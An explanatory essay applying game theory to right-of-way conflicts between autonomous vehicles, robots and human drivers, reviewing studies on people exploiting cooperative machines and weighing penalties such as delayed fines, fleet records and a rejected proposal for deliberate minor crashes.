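A certificate can also cover a vehicle's type. *LIDSA*, the system in which a language model assigns priority at a junction, distinguishes emergency, transit and normal vehicles. The four best models in its tests applied the priority rules correctly more than 98.8% of the time, but even a model that applies them perfectly will send the wrong vehicle first if it receives a false type. A correct type doesn't establish urgency either, since a genuine ambulance may not be responding to an emergency.

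Audits can check claims about a particular trip, because an urgent delivery usually leaves records, such as a pharmacy's order. The landlord can check a sample of claims afterwards and fine firms for false ones. If the landlord checks one claim in 20, the fine has to be more than 80 to deter a false claim worth 4, and 80 is as much as B's firm earns from 40 meetings with equal turns. An audit also comes too late to help a patient whose medicine was delayed by another agent's false claim of an emergency.

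None of these checks can establish what a crossing is worth to a firm, which may depend on its contracts and its customers' patience. The landlord therefore has to use prices, credits or a rule that doesn't require firms to report that value. A simple credit system would let each firm declare five trips a month urgent without giving a reason. A firm could still declare an ordinary trip urgent, but it would then have one fewer declaration for a trip that really is urgent.

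## Pressure on an agent that is known to give way

Suppose the two firms have agreed to take turns, and it is B's turn. A reaches the passage first and drives in anyway. Going would now cause a crash, so B stops, as its backup duty requires. A's firm earns 6 from a turn that only B's firm had the right to give up. A has made no false report about urgency, value or brakes, so checking its claims would not have prevented this.

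If A can do this once, it can do it at every meeting. B's firm then earns nothing, compared with 2 per meeting under the agreement.

### Commitment

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Thomas Schelling asked which of two dynamite trucks backs up when they meet on a road wide enough for one. He argued that a bargainer can win by giving up its freedom to retreat, provided the other side finds out in time to react. In an illustration usually credited to Herman Kahn, a driver playing Chicken throws the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it.

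A does something similar by entering the passage, because once it is halfway through, only B can easily avoid the crash. In Lercher and colleagues' simulations, a ship could likewise head straight for its destination and leave the others to adapt.

B's software also commits it, but to yielding. At any single meeting, its rule of never entering while A is inside is right, because stopping is worth 0 and going on is worth −20. But once A's firm knows the rule, it can predict before A sets off that B will stop. Taking B's turn would not be worthwhile if A's firm thought there was more than about a 23% chance that B would go on, the same threshold as at the traffic light. A's firm would have some doubt about whether a human driver would stop, because the driver might be looking at a phone, but thorough testing removes that doubt about a robot, so a good safety record makes it safer to push in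 front of the robot.

B's firm could instead program B to insist on its turns. If A's firm knew this and kept its own software flexible, A would stay out. But A's firm can install the same kind of program, so the choice of software is a game of Chicken that the firms play before their robots meet. If both firms commit to insisting, the robots crash and each firm loses 20, whereas neither would lose anything if both robots yielded. If the firms updated their software on the same night, they might not learn of each other's commitments until the crash.

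### Pedestrians and cautious cars

In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) applied game theory to people crossing the road. In his model, a pedestrian yields to a car with a human driver but crosses in front of a self-driving one. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* quotes his explanation that the pedestrian knows the self-driving car will not be drunk or distracted and will obey the law.

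To use invented figures, suppose a pedestrian gains 1 unit of value by crossing immediately and loses a million units if hit. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below about one in a million. If human drivers fail to stop once in 100,000 times and self-driving cars once in 10 million, the pedestrian waits for the human driver but steps out in front of the self-driving car.

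Some cities might welcome this. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball thinks self-driving cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians, although delays in traffic could make the cars less attractive to buyers. His prediction also depends on pedestrians recognising which cars drive themselves. Volvo planned to leave its test cars unmarked (Yvkoff, 2016, *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*).

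### Experiments with cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people take advantage of machines they expect to cooperate. In one experiment, 204 people each played a single game of Chicken for points worth 2 cents each. If both players yielded, each got 70 points. If only one yielded, that player got 20 and the other got 100. If neither yielded, both got nothing. Some participants faced another person, and others faced an AI agent that yielded as often as people had.

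Participants yielded to people 69% of the time and to the AI 56% of the time. They expected the AI to yield about as often as a person, with 70% predicting that the AI would yield and 67% predicting that a human partner would. Among those who expected their partner to yield, 73% yielded to a person and 57% to the AI.

The Trust game is a clearer test of exploitation, because the second player already knows that the first has cooperated. The second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the first player was human, 75% of second players chose the equal split, but only 34% did when the first player was an AI.

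Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan. The table shows how often participants cooperated, which in Chicken means yielding.

| Game | 2021 study, human partner | 2021 study, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
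| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | Not tested | Not tested |

In Stag Hunt, a player who lets down a cooperative partner also earns less, and the difference between human and AI partners was not statistically significant. This suggests that participants in the other games wanted more money and were not simply trying to beat a machine.

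In Japan, neither difference between human and AI partners was statistically significant. Japanese participants felt guiltier about exploiting an AI, rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. They may still have shown a weaker form of the same behaviour, given the ten-point difference in the Trust game. Drivers in Tokyo may therefore not treat a company's self-driving cars as drivers in Phoenix do.

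Unconditional cooperation may lead others to cooperate less. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, ran a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with 1,152 participants, who exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. People cooperated less with AI agents designed to be purely helpful than with other people. They cooperated about as much with other people as with "fair" agents, which weighed both sides' interests but slightly favoured their own.

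The fair agents occasionally broke promises to cooperate. The experiment does not show that people treated them better for this reason, and a robot that occasionally broke a promise to wait would cause crashes. The worst result in any of these games was a payoff of zero or a few lost points, so people might push less when their own car could be damaged.

### Driving near marked automated cars

*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) describes a field test with 18 drivers on a quiet Dutch road. A professional driver approached each participant in the same car at the same speed every time. In some runs, the car had a fake laser scanner on its roof and a sticker reading "Self-driving", and the driver kept his hands low on the wheel.

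Participants signalled by hand the last moment they would pull out in front of the car. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when it looked automated, and left less space in front of it after overtaking. Because the car drove the same way throughout, the difference probably came from what participants believed about it. For safety, though, nobody pulled out when they signalled.

Simulator studies have produced conflicting results. *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions* (Unni, Trende and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which drivers under time pressure were more likely to turn in front of automated cars. In the paper's own experiment, 13 drivers each made 100 left turns across traffic and could earn a bonus for finishing quickly. The researchers told them that the yellow, driverless cars drove defensively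 and braked faster than human drivers. The safety margins drivers left in front of those cars did not differ significantly from the margins they left in front of human-driven cars. With so few drivers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2022), in *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles*, found that drivers wanted larger gaps in front of cars that were recognisably automated and drove aggressively.

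That caution can delay drivers waiting to join a main road. In *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*, Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) used driving-simulator results from 114 people to model traffic at a T-junction. Recognisable automated cars that drove less defensively caused some of the longest delays on the side road. More defensive cars also caused long delays when there were many of them. Ignoring how human drivers adapt led to underestimating side-road delay by up to 75%.

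The largest comparison uses recordings of real traffic. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo and 3,172 in which one cut in front of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human driver. Among cases with similar speeds, the medians were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

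However, only 9.1% of the gaps in front of a Waymo were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human drivers. Alhuraish and colleagues also point out that Waymos leave more space ahead of them, which may change where people cut in. The recordings cannot show whether a driver was exploiting the Waymo's caution, had correctly judged that it would brake smoothly, or had simply seen a space.

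### Robotaxis on city streets

Carscoops' *PSA* describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hid behind a pole and then jumped into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab. The car stopped, and he kept trying to provoke a reaction. His behavior also affected an uninvolved driver, whose Jeep got stuck behind the Cybercab and had to change lanes.

Giving way can endanger passengers too. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that a passenger was helpless and in grave danger while vandals attacked a Waymo. A car that never drives towards people cannot carry its passenger away from a crowd that surrounds it.

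These incidents show what can happen but not how often it happens. To estimate a rate, researchers would also have to count the pedestrians who saw a robotaxi and let it pass, and compare them with pedestrians who met human drivers. The recordings of cut-ins allow a comparison of gaps but do not measure how often people step in front of robotaxis.

Companies are making their cars more assertive. A 2025 Wall Street Journal article compared Waymo's cars to New York cabbies. An assertive car can set off promptly when it has priority, or edge forward at a four-way stop to signal that it is about to go, and still brake if someone else goes first. This may discourage drivers who hope the car will hesitate, but not those who know it will always stop.

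### When future turns are worth more than a stolen one

A has more reason to respect B's turn if the two robots will meet again. Suppose they alternate turns, but if A ever takes one of B's, B has priority at every later meeting. Someone has to enforce this, or A could take the later turns in the same way. The landlord could do this by barring A from the passage whenever B is there.

Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of earning 1 at the next meeting. It is below 1 if the firm is impatient or the robots might not meet again. At a meeting where it is B's turn, A's firm can expect

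- 0 + 6δ + 0 + 6δ³ + … = 6δ/(1 − δ²) if A always respects B's turns
- 6 + 0 + 0 + 0 + … = 6 if A takes this one.

Respecting B's turn is at least as good if δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 1, which means δ² + δ ≥ 1. The smallest δ that satisfies this is

δ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

The value of a crossing cancels out, so B's firm would face the same threshold if it were tempted to take A's turns. If the chance of another meeting is only 60%, δ cannot exceed 0.6, and A takes B's turn. The threshold is higher on a day when A's crossing is unusually valuable, rising to about 0.744 if crossing today is worth 10 and later crossings are worth 6.

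The penalty can be temporary. Losing only its next turn would never deter A, because a later turn is worth less than one now. If A loses its next two turns, it complies when δ + δ³ ≥ 1, or when δ is at least about 0.682. That threshold is only slightly higher than the one for permanent loss, and the shorter penalty does much less harm if A entered because of a faulty clock. It also leaves A with something to lose, unlike the animals in Grafen's desperado effect.

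### When nobody can recognise the offender

All this assumes that the landlord knows which robot took the turn. Suppose the landlord identifies A with probability q each time, and otherwise the robots go on alternating as before. By taking one turn, A gains 6 now and risks losing its future turns with probability q. It complies only if

q × 6δ/(1 − δ²) ≥ 6.

| Chance of identifying A | Smallest δ at which A complies |
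|---|---|
| 100% | 0.618 |
| 50% | 0.781 |
| 10% | 0.951 |
| 0% | None |

If nobody can recognise A, it loses no future turns by taking B's turn, however patient its firm is, and it can do the same at every later meeting. Punishing every robot that looks like A would not solve this, because A would lose its turns whether or not it had taken B's, and so would the other robots.

Most drivers are in this position towards one another. A driver who cuts off a stranger on a motorway will probably never meet that person again, or would not recognise them if they did.

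### Stackelberg punishment

Game theorists have long known that the threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation when players meet repeatedly. But punishing can reduce the punisher's own payoff, and some punishments are dangerous. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the punishment that reduces the punisher's payoff least.

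They start from the Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best response to it. The leader chooses the strategy that earns it the most, given that response. A Stackelberg punishment adds a limit, θ, on what the follower can earn. If π is the leader's strategy and M(π) is the follower's best response, the leader chooses π to

maximise V_leader(π, M(π)) subject to V_follower(π, M(π)) ≤ θ.

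In their experiment, a human participant and a software agent each drove a car in an online game with a one-lane bridge. In each of 20 rounds, one car started closer to the bridge and had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

To compute the punishment, Cooper and colleagues simplified the game to four positions for each car. Without a limit on the human's earnings, the software's best strategy was always to take the bridge first, whoever had the right of way. A car that could commit to a strategy, and whose only goal was to save its own time, would therefore bully the human driver. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge forever, but the researchers set θ at 2 cents, which made the software's car block the human for about 18 seconds before finishing its crossing.

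For a control group of 18 people, the software always backed off to avoid a collision. For the other 37, it also backed off when a participant forced it to, but punished that participant in the next round. If the participant then respected the right of way, the software returned to normal. It sounded its horn while a participant was bullying it and throughout each round of punishment.

About 15% of each group never bullied the car. The remaining 16 control participants all bullied it more than once. In the punishment group, 14 of the remaining 31 stopped after the first time, and most of the others stopped within a few rounds. In the control group, 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the punishment group.

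The result supports a delayed penalty, because the car backed off at the moment of danger and responded only in the next round. The horn may have contributed, since the groups differed in both the horn and the punishment. Participants' comments suggest that losing money mattered more than the horn. One wrote that any gain from barging through was "quickly lost in the next round".

This penalty would be a poor choice for a public road. While punishing the human, the software took the bridge even when the human had the right of way. No other cars were waiting in the game, but on a real bridge an 18-second blockage would delay everyone in the queue, possibly including an ambulance.

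### Why B should not threaten to crash

Templeton (2019), in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities*, proposes a more radical deterrent. On rare occasions, an empty self-driving car with the right of way would refuse to yield. It would brake enough to avoid a serious impact but still allow a minor collision. The other driver would then face the damage, a ticket and an insurance claim. Templeton suggests that even one such crash in 100 confrontations would make drivers keep their distance.

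A one-in-100 chance of a crash would not deter A. Taking B's turn would still be worth 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 20 = 5.74, and A's firm would have to lose at least 594 in a crash before taking the turn stopped being worthwhile. The threat might work on ordinary roads, where a driver who cuts in saves only a few seconds and so has much less to gain, but the case against the threat does not depend on whether it works.

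The threat is credible only if the car sometimes carries it out, and the car cannot control who gets hurt. Templeton acknowledges in the comments below his article that a car may be unable to see children in another vehicle. A collision predicted to be minor could push that vehicle into a cyclist. The other driver may also have made a mistake or had a brake failure, in which case the threat could not have deterred them and the crash would achieve nothing.

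A commenter on the article objects that deliberately causing an avoidable crash is illegal, and that teaching drivers a lesson is no defence. The plan also removes the backup duty when the other agent has failed to yield, which is the situation the duty exists for. If both companies adopted the plan and two of their cars each calculated that they had the right of way, neither might brake. A contract that let B enter the passage while A was inside would fail the safety test, regardless of what A had done.

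Templeton also suggests that a fleet could keep a record of drivers who cut it off and yield to them less readily. This has the same flaw, and misidentifying a driver could lead to a crash with an innocent one. Yvkoff mentions the possibility of absolving self-driving cars of responsibility for accidents when others break the rules. That would weaken a company's reason to brake for a pedestrian who steps out unlawfully.

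### Penalties that come later

A safer approach is for B to stop every time and for A's firm to face the consequences afterwards. B's response to danger then never depends on who is at fault.

A fine taken from the firm's deposit can work even if the robots never meet again, as long as it is high enough to account for undetected violations. Compensating B's firm for its loss of 4 would not be enough, because A's firm would still gain 2 each time it took a turn without asking.

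Liability has a similar limit. A driver who forces a robotaxi to brake can owe damages if the car behind runs into it, and this protects bystanders as well as the robotaxi company. But most incidents delay someone by only a few seconds, and hardly anyone would sue over that.

When a company's cars share their records, a series of small incidents can become worth pursuing. A driver who cuts off one of the company's 1,000 cars may not meet that car again for years, but could meet another from the same fleet tomorrow. The company can recognise a pattern that no single car would see and use it as evidence for a penalty, while its cars continue to brake for the driver as they would for anyone else.

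Templeton suggests that companies take their strongest cases to prosecutors. Passengers could press a button to save the video of an incident, and the company would report only the worst offenders. He expects prosecutors to listen to a large company with well-prepared evidence, although they might ignore an individual driver's complaint. In the comments, he says this is better than a deliberate collision.

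| Remedy | What it requires | Can it work if the two never meet again? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed fine | A record of whose turn it was, and a way to collect | Yes | A low fine becomes a price for taking turns |
| Loss of future priority | Recognition of the offender, and someone to enforce the loss | No | The offender may not return |
| Fleet memory | Shared records and reliable identification | Yes, if another car from the fleet meets the offender | It can lead to widespread tracking |
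| Report to an authority | Evidence that the authority accepts | Yes | It is slow, and authorities may ignore minor cases |
| Liability for harm | Proof of who caused a loss | Yes | Small delays are rarely worth a claim |

For two firms at one passage, a fine backed by deposits is probably best, with the loss of a few turns for repeated violations. On public roads, companies could report serious or repeated cases to an authority that decides on the penalty. These measures don't help much with pedestrians, who are hard to identify because they have no number plates. Yvkoff mentions drop-off points on quieter streets and barriers between people and cars, which would reduce the problem without identifying anyone.

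### Mistakes, surveillance and bystanders

Even accurate software can flag many innocent people when offenders are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 drivers deliberately push in front of robotaxis. At each encounter, the software flags 95% of these offenders and 5% of everyone else. After one encounter with each driver, it has flagged 95 offenders and 495 innocent drivers, so 84% of the flagged drivers are innocent.

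Requiring three flags in three encounters would leave about 86 offenders and only one innocent driver. But this assumes the errors are independent. If a camera keeps misreading one number plate as another, the same innocent driver could get all three flags. A rental car may also have a different driver each time, so a penalty attached to the car could fall on somebody who has never pushed in. Accused drivers need to be able to see and challenge the recording before they lose anything.

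Better identification usually means more surveillance. Templeton says cars should remember the number plate, and perhaps the face, of a driver who cuts them off, but should not watch the roads constantly. But to recognise that driver later, the cars would have to check the plates or faces of everyone they pass. A company could limit the surveillance by saving only the seconds around an incident, deleting the recording if no case follows, and never searching for faces.

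A company that gathers the evidence also has an interest in the outcome. It could report a competitor's cars and overlook its own, or treat an honest mistake as bullying. At the passage, B's firm would gain 4 for every turn A lost, so it would have reason to accuse A falsely. The landlord should therefore rely on a sensor that neither firm controls.

The penalty should also fall only on the offender. Blocking a bridge delays the drivers behind, and braking sharply in front of someone who cut in earlier could injure their passengers. A fine on A's firm does neither, and B can keep stopping for A as it did before.
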